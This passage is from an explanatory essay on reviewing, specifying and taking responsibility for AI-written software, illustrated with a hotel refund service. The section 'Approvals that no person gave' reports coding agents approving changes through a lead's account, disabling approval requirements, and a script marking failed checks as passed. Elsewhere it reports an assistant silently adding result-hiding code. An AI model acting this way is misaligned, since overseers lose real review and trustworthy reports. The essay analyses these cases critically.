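
Garg also tested whether a specification helps the model that writes the code. A weak model had a pass rate of 23.8% on the banking service when it wrote the code directly, and the same rate when a single prompt asked for a specification and then the code. When it wrote the specification first and implemented it in a fresh step, the rate rose to 45%.

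The comparison used only four runs, and the difference wasn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.18). The better method also ran the model twice, so the second pass may explain some of the gain. A fairer comparison would have the model draft the code and then rewrite it in a fresh step without a specification. A strong model that already did well on the task gained only about 2 points.

On easier tasks, each consisting of one function, two strong assistants passed 59% when they wrote code immediately, 92% when they wrote a specification first, and 95% when they only reasoned about unusual cases first. Most of the gain seems to come from thinking before coding, which many current models do without a special instruction. Garg recommends reserving the full process for difficult work with many constraints. The hotel owner can also read a written specification and object to it, a benefit that pass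 rates don't measure.

### Errors in work that looks finished

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how well people catch a coding agent's mistakes when nothing signals them. They gave 36 people short Python tasks to do with an agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted fault that the supplied checks didn't detect. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

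Participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 34 of the 43 cases where the fault remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but testing one charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 23 of the 71 cases, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence of the fault, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant. A reviewer can guard against both problems by choosing a test for a particular rule and writing down the expected answer before running it.

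A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is only suggestive.

Reading a specification instead of code doesn't avoid the problem. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers whether AI-written postconditions correctly described short functions. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct postconditions and 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing on the latter. They were about equally confident in both cases.

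One of the paper's examples shows how easy such errors are to miss. A function reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Its postcondition checks for a close pair with `i != j`, but i and j are the numbers themselves, not their positions. For the list [2, 2] and a threshold of 1, the right answer is "true", but the postcondition rejects it because `i != j` excludes pairs of equal numbers.

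Suppose one postcondition in ten is wrong and reviewers are as accurate as those in the study. They would approve 51% of the wrong ones and 74% of the right ones, so the share of approved postconditions that are wrong would be

`0.1 × 0.51 / (0.1 × 0.51 + 0.9 × 0.74) ≈ 0.07`

Review would reduce the error rate from 10% to 7%, but reviewers would reject a quarter of the correct postconditions. English explanations gave no overall benefit. With poor explanations, programmers were less accurate than with good ones and more confident than with none. Anyone who approves a formal specification from an English summary should therefore also see a few example inputs and outputs.

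Errors may become harder to catch as agents make fewer of them. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling data missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one condition, where one item in ten was a target, they missed more than half of the targets. Combining more people's judgements didn't help there, since a majority vote improves on individuals only when each is right more often than not. Code review differs from data labelling, but reviewers also spend most of their time reading correct code.

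Evidence from real projects is harder to interpret. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code on GitHub. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of their reviews to 36.6% in the second. They may have become less careful, but the agents' code may also have improved over those months.

### What AI reviewers catch

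AI reviewers don't get bored, and they are improving quickly. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tested review agents on 1,000 past changes to open-source software, each containing a human-confirmed bug. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time, for about $3 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, reached 47.7%. Newer models have come out since, so today's rate is probably higher.

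Yang and colleagues also state that humans alone catch 50% of the bugs, and that humans and the best agent together would catch 82.1%. The 50% results from how they chose the bugs, not from human skill. They took half from comments by human reviewers and half from faults that people discovered after the change went in. The 82.1% is the first half plus the 64.2% of the second half that the agent caught. The 64.2% is the most useful of these figures, because it covers only bugs that human reviewers had missed.

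Performance was up to 25.5% lower on one large company's private code, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the project. Across six leading models, agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the description of the change both stated what the code was supposed to do. An agent's summary of its own work can mislead a reviewer in the same way.

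Giving people an AI review to start from may not help them find the most serious faults. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but did not significantly improve it on questions the AI had got wrong. It therefore seems sensible for people to check the most important rules before they read the AI's comments.

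### Where to look first

Agents can write more code than people can review. Depierre (2026), in *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument*, puts the limits of effective review at about an hour per session and 400 lines per hour. At that rate, reviewing the 10,000 lines an agent might write in a day would take 25 hours. Of 116 developers surveyed for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it, and 30% said they skimmed it or ran it immediately.

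A team can decide what to read by estimating how much loss each minute of review would prevent. For each rule, let p be the chance that the code breaks it, m the chance that every other check misses this, L the resulting loss, r the chance that a reader notices the fault and t the reading time in minutes. Then the value of a minute's reading is

`p × m × L × r / t`

The estimates below are invented, but they show how the calculation works for the hotel:

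| Rule | p | m | L | r | t | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds go only to the card that paid | 2% | 50% | $20,000 | 50% | 20 | $5.00 |
| No refunds after the deadline | 5% | 10% | $5,000 | 50% | 10 | $1.25 |
| Gallery photos appear in the right order | 20% | 80% | $50 | 90% | 10 | $0.72 |

The card rule comes first even though the code is least likely to break it. It would still come first if its estimate were three times too high. The deadline rule matters less to the reader because tests already cover it well.

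For most software, this reasoning leads to roughly the following order:

1. Start with actions that nobody can undo, such as paying out money, deleting records or emailing every guest. Find every place in the code that can trigger one, including places that the request never mentioned.
2. Check who is allowed to do what, and how the software exchanges data with other systems. At the hotel, this includes what happens if the payment company receives the same refund instruction twice.
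3. Go through the approved rules and find the code and the evidence for each. In the banking projects described in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), the AI sometimes silently dropped tasks or whole sections once specifications grew beyond a few pages.
4. Read any changes the agent made to the tests, the specification or the settings that enforce them.
5. Ask the agent to list the choices that the specification left open, and take the consequential ones to the owner.

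A reader can usually skip formatting, as well as code that a verifier has proved correct against a specification someone has checked. But some review time is worth spending on randomly chosen code, because the estimates of p are guesses and the worst fault may be where nobody thought to look. Reading some code closely may also help reviewers keep the ability to do it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from practitioners' comments, argues that hurried reviews erode reviewers' skill and their understanding of the code, which makes later reviews worse.

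Checking the specification comes before all of this, and an AI can do a first pass. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, a model reviewed 20 documents, such as specifications and plans, and on first review reported a problem serious enough to block approval in 15 of them. The researchers didn't check how many of these problems were real.

Software can also direct people's attention, but it is hard to tell whether this improves the result. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes a tool that scores how far a change departs from its author's stated intent. Showing authors the score reduced the departure by about 6 points more than ordinary revision did. However, teams later reversed 0.33% of these changes, compared with the usual 0.17%. Developers may have used the tool on riskier changes, so the higher rate doesn't show that the tool did harm.

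### Approvals that no person gave

A record of approval is useful only if a person made the decision. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) analysed twelve weeks of agent-driven development at the financial start-up Bashi AI. From 3 October, every change to the main program, except those by bots, needed approval from someone other than its author. For 71 of the 263 changes that followed, the only approval was one that a coding agent submitted through the technical lead's account. The platform recorded each as an ordinary approval by the lead.

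The lead may have told the agent to approve some or all of these changes, but the records don't show who decided. Manji also found agents that turned off the approval requirement for individual changes, and a script that recorded failed checks as passed. Giving agents a separate login, without permission to approve changes or alter the rules, would prevent most of this.

### Who is liable

Seemann argues that better software won't remove the need for someone to take the blame. Even if AI-written programs have fewer defects than any human team's, some defects will remain, and a few will cause people to lose their money or their lives. Seemann imagines a judge telling the person who approved the release, "I can't send an LLM to prison, but I *can* sentence you". In an earlier post, *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (2026), Seemann predicts that AI companies will say they never intended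 their systems to work unsupervised, and that managers will say they relied on the engineer's technical judgement.

Seemann's argument is convincing about blame at work but less so about prison. His example is James Robert Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who went to prison over the company's emissions scandal. But that software was designed to cheat emissions tests, and Liang knew it. If an engineer approves a release in good faith and misses a bug, the more likely consequences are that the engineer loses their job or the company has to pay compensation.

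Stanford Law School's commentary on StrongDM's unreviewed software asks whether liability would fall on the engineers who designed the process, the AI provider or the company that sold the product. It argues that existing legal frameworks assume somebody looked at the work. Vendors still use the disclaimers they used when people wrote and reviewed every line. The commentary suggests that vendors could instead offer warranties based on test results, such as how many scenarios the software passes, but reports that nobody has yet.

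In the EU, the law does not always assume that someone looked at the code. The new product liability law, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software as a product and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. People who suffer harm must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A manufacturer therefore can't escape liability just by showing that a person reviewed the code. It can generally argue that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, but this would be hard to argue about a fault that anyone reading the code would have seen.

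The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. A hotel guest whose refund never arrives would have to rely on contract or consumer law, normally in a claim against the hotel, whoever wrote the software. In the United States, software companies have long had strong protection from liability, although *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes that protection as beginning to weaken.

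Garg also cites the human-oversight requirements of the EU's AI Act. Those apply to AI systems the law classes as high-risk, and ordinary software doesn't become a high-risk AI system just because an AI wrote it.

Safety-critical industries regulate how developers work as well as what they produce. DO-178C, the standard that aviation authorities accept for aircraft software, requires developers to trace code to requirements and verify it against them. For the most critical software, someone other than the author must do much of the verification. A team that wants to rely on a tool's output without checking it must first *qualify* the tool by providing evidence that it is dependable enough for that use. It is hard to see how anyone could do this for a general-purpose language model. Qualifying a tool that verifies the model's code is more realistic, and a supplement to the standard, DO-333,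 already allows formal proofs to replace some tests. IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, also sets stricter requirements when a failure could cause more serious harm.

### What a signature should cover

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition for holding a person responsible for a system: its behaviour must be traceable to someone who understood it and could influence it. A technical lead who approves 10,000 unread lines can influence the release but may understand very little of it. The lead can meet this condition without reading every line, but needs to know what the software must do, what evidence there is that it does so, and what nobody has checked.

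A sign-off can state this. At the hotel, the owner could sign for the refund rule after going through six example cancellations. A developer could sign for the code that sends money, naming the version they read, and note that nobody has read the photo gallery code. If a refund later goes to the wrong card, it will be clear who checked that code and what they checked it against. Both people also need enough time to check and the authority to stop the release. Otherwise they would be accepting blame for a decision somebody else had already made.

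## Keeping intent recoverable as the software changes

A sign-off covers one version of the software. When the owner later asks for a change, whoever makes it needs to know which parts of the current behaviour somebody wanted, and why. The code is the only record that always exists, but the same code can be consistent with many different intentions.

### What code leaves out

The hotel's code contains the condition `hours_left >= 48`. The owner may have chosen 48 because rooms are hard to resell at shorter notice, or because the contract with the travel agency requires it. The code is the same either way, but if the agency contract ends, an owner who chose 48 because of the contract can drop the rule, while one who chose it because of resale would probably want to keep it.

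More formally, any program C meets a whole range of postconditions. The weakest is "true", and the strictest is

`y = C(x)`

which accepts only what the program already does. If the program is correct, what the owner wants lies somewhere in this range, but the code doesn't show where. If the program has a bug, the strictest postcondition turns the bug into a requirement, as a misled specification does.

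Tests can preserve bugs in the same way. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted small faults in 145 past changes to three Python libraries, using only faults that the libraries' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the changed code without seeing the correct version. Depending on the library, 8% to 17% of the model's tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code, while 2% to 5% exposed it. One fault made a SciPy function reject its own default settings, and the model wrote a test that required this error.

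Those percentages include tests that failed on the faulty code, which ordinary test generators throw away. Of the tests that such a tool would keep, 11% to 29% enforced the fault. The faults were mechanical edits and Haiku 4.5 is a small model, so the rates may not apply to current agents. When the researchers carried the faults forward through later changes, 83% to 91% of the tests that had enforced a fault still did, and nearly all the others stopped only because someone had rewritten the faulty code. A developer who fixes such a fault will see a test fail, as if the fix had broken something.

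*Project Prometheus* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reports much better results from inferred specifications, but it relied on the developers' own fixes to check them. The agent fixed 520 of 680 known Java bugs without a specification. For the other 160, a second model inferred one from the code and a failing test, and the agent then fixed 119 of them. Wang and Huang used an inferred specification only if the buggy program failed it and the developers' corrected program passed it. In real use, the corrected program doesn't exist yet, so a person would have to judge the specification instead.

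### Naur's "theory" of a program

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) argues that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, which Naur called a *theory*. Someone who has the theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, justify why it is the way it is, and see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur thought documents could never fully convey the theory, because it depends on recognising similarities between real situations. People can do this, as they can recognise faces, without being able to write down the rules.

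His main example is a compiler. One group wrote it, and a second group, which had full documentation and the first group's advice, set out to extend it. In several major cases, the second group proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's simplicity, although the documentation discussed the better solution at length. The first group spotted the problem instantly. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that advice, and about ten years later, their additions had made the original structure useless.

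Naur said a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. The program may keep running, and its death becomes visible only when nobody can respond intelligently to a request for a change. He considered it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documentation alone and advised new teams to discard the old code and solve the problem from scratch.

This definition seems too strong, because it implies that a program that agents wrote and nobody read was never alive. The hotel owner still has the part of the theory that concerns guests and refunds, and the agent may have had something like the rest while it worked. But the agent's part may not last. A practitioner quoted in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) points out that a departing engineer leaves memories, notes and messages behind, while the knowledge in an AI session's context is "simply gone" when the session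 ends.

Naur's evidence was also a few cases from experience, all involving human readers. A new agent can reread every file before each change, and it may make the change well. Rewriting a program from scratch also takes much less work now. But if the owner asks a new agent why the deadline is 48 hours, it can make up a plausible reason. And a team that rewrites the program still has to know what the old one was for.

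Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, distinguishes two losses. *Cognitive debt* is a team's loss of shared understanding, and *intent debt* is the lack of a written record of goals, constraints and reasons. Storey describes a student team that stalled in week eight because nobody could explain why it had made certain design decisions. The paper advises recording intent when people make the decisions, because it sometimes can't be recovered later. It also warns that AI-written explanations can make a team feel it understands a system when it doesn't. A prototype in *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) therefore leaves people to select and explain the links between user needs, decisions, code and tests.

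Burns, Elbaum and colleagues take a similar view in *Beyond Code*, an August 2026 workshop report from the Computing Community Consortium, a US body that brings researchers together to set research directions. They write that when AI generates a system, the reasons for large and small design choices are "entirely lost", and that later teams will struggle to maintain the system. They recommend research into ways to record how the user's intent became a specification, and how and why the specification changed.

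This is the judgement of a workshop of academic, government and industry specialists, and the report gives no measurements of how often reasons disappear. It states that its opinions are not necessarily those of the National Science Foundation, which funds the consortium. "Entirely lost" is also an overstatement where someone has kept the conversation with the agent.

### Recovering a specification from the conversation

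Paltenghi and Chandra (2026), in *AfterVibe*, tested how much such conversations preserve. They work at Meta and used 72 real coding sessions from a company's internal assistant. Their system works as follows:

1. A model reads the conversation and the resulting code change. It writes a specification with the purpose, the essential design decisions, any facts that an agent couldn't discover from the rest of the code, and a list of required behaviours.
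2. A new agent receives this specification and the code as it was before the change, but not the conversation or the original change. It tries to make the change again.
3. Graders compare the new version with the original.

The score runs from 0 to 6:

`score = 3 × share of tests passed + 2 × share of conditions met + 1 if the whole matches`

The tests come from commands used in the session. A model writes the conditions from the conversation, the original code and the developer's summary, without seeing the specification. Another model judges whether the whole matches.

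In one session, a developer rewrote a tool for deleting leftover records. The rebuild from AfterVibe's specification scored 6. The rebuild from the developer's own summary passed neither test, met 3 of 12 conditions and failed the overall comparison, for a score of 0.5. Among other things, the summary left out the requirement that the tool count failures to read a record separately from failures to delete one.

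Across all graded tasks, AfterVibe's specifications averaged 5.06 and developers' summaries averaged 4.23, though developers write summaries for people who can also see the code. Only 54% of the rebuilds from AfterVibe's specifications passed all three graders. Rewriting the weaker specifications up to three times raised the average to 5.74, but that average counts only the best attempt at each task, and the model that rewrote them was given the original code and the conditions that the rebuild had failed.

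The tests were a much weaker grader than the conditions. They carry half the weight, but in 58% of tasks they also passed on the code from before the change, so an agent that did nothing could expect at least 1.7 points. No task's full set of conditions passed on the old code. The specifications contained 39% of the distinctive names and values in the original code. A more detailed version contained 63% and scored 5.55, partly because it gave the new agent more to copy.

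Even a perfect score wouldn't show that anybody wanted what the original code does. In AfterVibe, whatever the developer accepted counts as the requirement. If an agent chose a 24-hour deadline and the developer didn't notice, the specification will include that deadline, the new agent will build it, and every grader will approve. Agreement among several rebuilds wouldn't show what anybody wanted either. When two rebuilds from the same specification both failed, their code was almost as similar as when both passed, which suggests that gaps in the specification led agents to the same wrong answer.

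AfterVibe is more useful for giving people something to read. Its specifications were, on average, about a sixth as long as the code changes, and an owner who sees "24 hours" in a list of essential decisions can object to it.

### Adding a refund

Suppose the hotel's payment service refunds only cancelled bookings, and the owner now asks an agent to "let the front desk refund part of a bill when something goes wrong during a stay". The request is one sentence long, but it affects most of what the service already does:

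| Current behaviour | Who decided it | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Guests who cancel at least 48 hours before arrival get a full refund | Owner | Still holds |
| Refunds go only to the card that paid | Owner | Still holds |
| No guest gets back more than they paid | Owner | Still holds, but needs new code |
| There are no refunds after the deadline | Owner | Now applies only to cancellations |
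| A repeated refund instruction pays only once | Owner | Still holds, but needs new code |
| The service spots repeats by their booking number | Agent | Has to change |
| Every refund puts the room back on sale | Nobody | Has to change |

The third rule shows how a change can break a rule that still applies. The old code compares each refund with the price, which was enough when a booking could have only one refund. Now a guest who paid $300 could get $200 for a broken shower and $150 for a noisy night. Each refund is below $300, but together they come to $350, so the code has to compare the total with the price.

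The booking number causes the opposite problem. It was a reasonable way to spot repeats while each booking had at most one refund. After the change, the service would treat the second of two genuine refunds as a repeat and not pay it. A specification inferred from the old code could easily include "one refund per booking" as if the owner had asked for it.

The booking software puts a room back on sale whenever it issues a refund, though nobody decided that it should. This happened to work because every refund followed a cancellation. If the behavior stays, the software will offer an occupied room to new guests when someone gets a $50 refund for a cold breakfast.

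Undecided behaviour can be much more elaborate than this. *Black box AI drift*, a designer's article for Stack Overflow, describes asking an AI assistant for a simple rule to flag a pattern in code. The assistant added a filtering system that silently hid some results, and the designer found it only by noticing an unfamiliar constant as the code scrolled past.

For the rules that people did write down, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecPath*, give a simple way to calculate which apply after a change:

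`new rules = (old rules \ cancelled rules) ∪ added rules`

At the hotel, the change removes the rule "no refunds after the deadline". It adds a narrower version that covers only cancellations and a rule that lets the front desk refund part of a bill. All the other old rules still apply, even though the request doesn't mention them.

Wu and colleagues tested whether agents can work out the current requirements when instructions arrive in different ways. They gave 14 combinations of model and agent software the same final requirements in five versions: stated all at once, repeated, split across messages, reached by replacing an earlier instruction, or reached by withdrawing one. Average success hardly differed between versions. But in 35 of the 100 complete comparisons where an agent succeeded with the requirements stated all at once, it failed with at least one of the other four versions.

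That figure sounds worse than it is. If each of the four extra runs had an independent 10% chance of failing for any reason, about 34% of the comparisons would include at least one failure. Repetition alone also caused more failures than replacing a rule did, and the study used only five tasks. The study gives a good reason to check an agent's list of current rules before the agent starts, but little evidence that agents have particular trouble with cancelled rules.

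The formula can't help with behaviour that nobody wrote down, such as putting the room back on sale. To deal with such behaviour before a change, the agent in *OSFoundry* (2026), a system for building operating systems with agents, extracts the relevant existing behaviour from the code, asks the developer about anything unresolved, and looks at the code again after each answer. For the hotel, the useful question would be "Refunds currently put the room back on sale. Should these?"

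### Records that survive a change

Many software teams already keep *architecture decision records*. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), each one gives the context of a decision, the decision itself, its status and its consequences, and teams keep old records after newer ones replace them. The paper points out that the format has no place for who had the authority to decide, or for what the decision leaves unsettled. Records for the hotel could add both:

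```
RULE 4, version 2
Rule:         No refund for cancelling under 48 hours before arrival
Status:       deliberate
Decided by:   owner
Reason:       the hotel rarely resells rooms at shorter notice
Replaces:     version 1, "No refunds after the deadline"
Leaves open:  refunds for problems during a stay (see rule 9)
Tests:        cancel_47_hours, cancel_48_hours

CHOICE 31
Choice:       Spot repeated refunds by booking number
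Status:       incidental
Decided by:   coding agent
Must keep:    rule 6, a repeated instruction pays only once
Tests:        repeat_refund
```

The status is the most useful line for the next agent, which can replace an incidental choice without asking as long as rule 6 still holds. Only the owner can change a deliberate choice. Older software also needs a third status, "unknown", for behaviour that nobody can explain. The owner doesn't have to review all the unknown behaviour at once, since each change needs answers only about the behaviour it affects.

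Links between rules and tests help people decide what to fix when a test fails. If the change cancelled the rule behind the test, someone should update the test. If the rule still holds, the new code is probably wrong. A test with no rule behind it may only record what the code once did, like the tests Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for the faulty libraries. An agent shouldn't be free to resolve a failure by editing the test.

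The hotel may also need two versions of a rule at once. If in March the owner changes the deadline from 48 hours to 72, guests who booked in February will expect the 48 hours they agreed to. The software has to apply both versions until the last of those guests has arrived, so each version needs a start date and a statement of which bookings it covers.

Keeping all this up to date is the hard part. *Lore* (2026) observes that decision records often become outdated because they are separate from the code, and that they rarely cover small choices, such as how one function handles errors. It proposes storing the reasons in the message saved with each change to the code. This permanently ties a reason to the change it explains, but the reason can still stop being true, for instance when the hotel starts using a site that resells rooms at the last minute.

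People also won't write down hundreds of small choices by hand. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) describes a tool that records them automatically while a model generates the code. Such records can show that the 24-hour deadline was the model's assumption, which makes it easier to find and question, but recording it doesn't mean the owner chose it. The records must also be accurate. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study in which an architecture document helped a model follow the intended design, and concludes that such guidance helps only if it is correct.

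### Which record should last

If agents can rewrite code cheaply, a team has to decide what it will keep when the code changes completely. There are three main candidates:

| | Code | Natural-language specification | Formal specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Everything the program does, wanted or not | Whatever people wrote down, open to interpretation | Whatever people formalised, with an exact meaning |
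| Reasons for decisions | Only in comments | Easy to include | Only in comments |
| Who can check it | Programmers | The owner | Specialists |
| How to check new code against it | Run both versions and compare | Ask a person or a model | Use a verifier |
| Main risk | Bugs look like requirements | Two readers build different things | Nobody notices a missing rule |

Paltenghi and Chandra hope that natural-language specifications will become the main record, but their results suggest this is premature. If a program consisted of ten changes like theirs, and each rebuild independently had a 54% chance of passing every check, all ten would pass about once in 440 attempts. Better models would raise those odds but wouldn't remove the ambiguity in the specifications.

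*rewrite all the code all the time*, an essay by a researcher in formal verification, argues that people should keep and carefully audit formal specifications, and treat code as disposable, like compiler output. The specification would have to be so exact that *any* program meeting it was acceptable, even one written by a hostile competitor. The researcher doubts that natural language can ever be that exact, even in a structured form such as EARS. One example is a vending machine that must dispense a product when the customer inserts "payment equal to the cost". EARS gives the keywords around this phrase a fixed meaning but leaves the phrase itself open to interpretation.

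A follow-up, *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL*, compares this to databases. Programmers write a query that describes the data they want, and the database works out a plan for finding it. They save the query but not the plan, which can be different every time. The follow-up also explains how to keep old data usable by making the existing database's format part of the next version's specification.

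The most serious objection is that a complete specification of a large program may be as hard to read as the code. The author replies that specifications can leave out the methods that make code fast, which account for much of its complexity. This argument is strongest for heavily optimised software. A hotel's booking system has many rules but little optimisation, so its specification might not be much shorter than its code. Rules also interact, as the refund example shows, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of rules, from 190 pairs for 20 rules to 19,900 for 200.

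A second reply is that people don't have to read most of the specification. If a verifier proves a property of the whole system, the specifications of internal parts become steps in the proof, and a mistake in one either makes the proof fail or has no effect on that property. The owner could then read "no guest gets back more than they paid" and skip the specification of how the payment and booking modules communicate. This is a good answer for internal parts, but it doesn't help with the refund policy, because the policy doesn't follow from any simpler rule the owner could read instead.

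Owners who can't read formal logic would also need it translated. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to do this and considers the risk of losing subtleties manageable. That may be right for a single rule with a few worked examples, but it is harder to believe for 200 rules that affect one another.

It makes sense for the hotel to keep all three and agree in advance which one takes priority when they conflict. The owner's approved sentences and examples should come first, because they are the only record the owner can check. The rules about money should have formal versions, so that a verifier can check every rewrite against them. The old code should come last, but the hotel shouldn't delete it. The SQL comparison admits that users come to depend on undocumented features, but calls such features bad. Even so, if the hotel accountant's spreadsheet stops working because it relied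 on each booking having at most one refund, the old code may be the only place to find out why.
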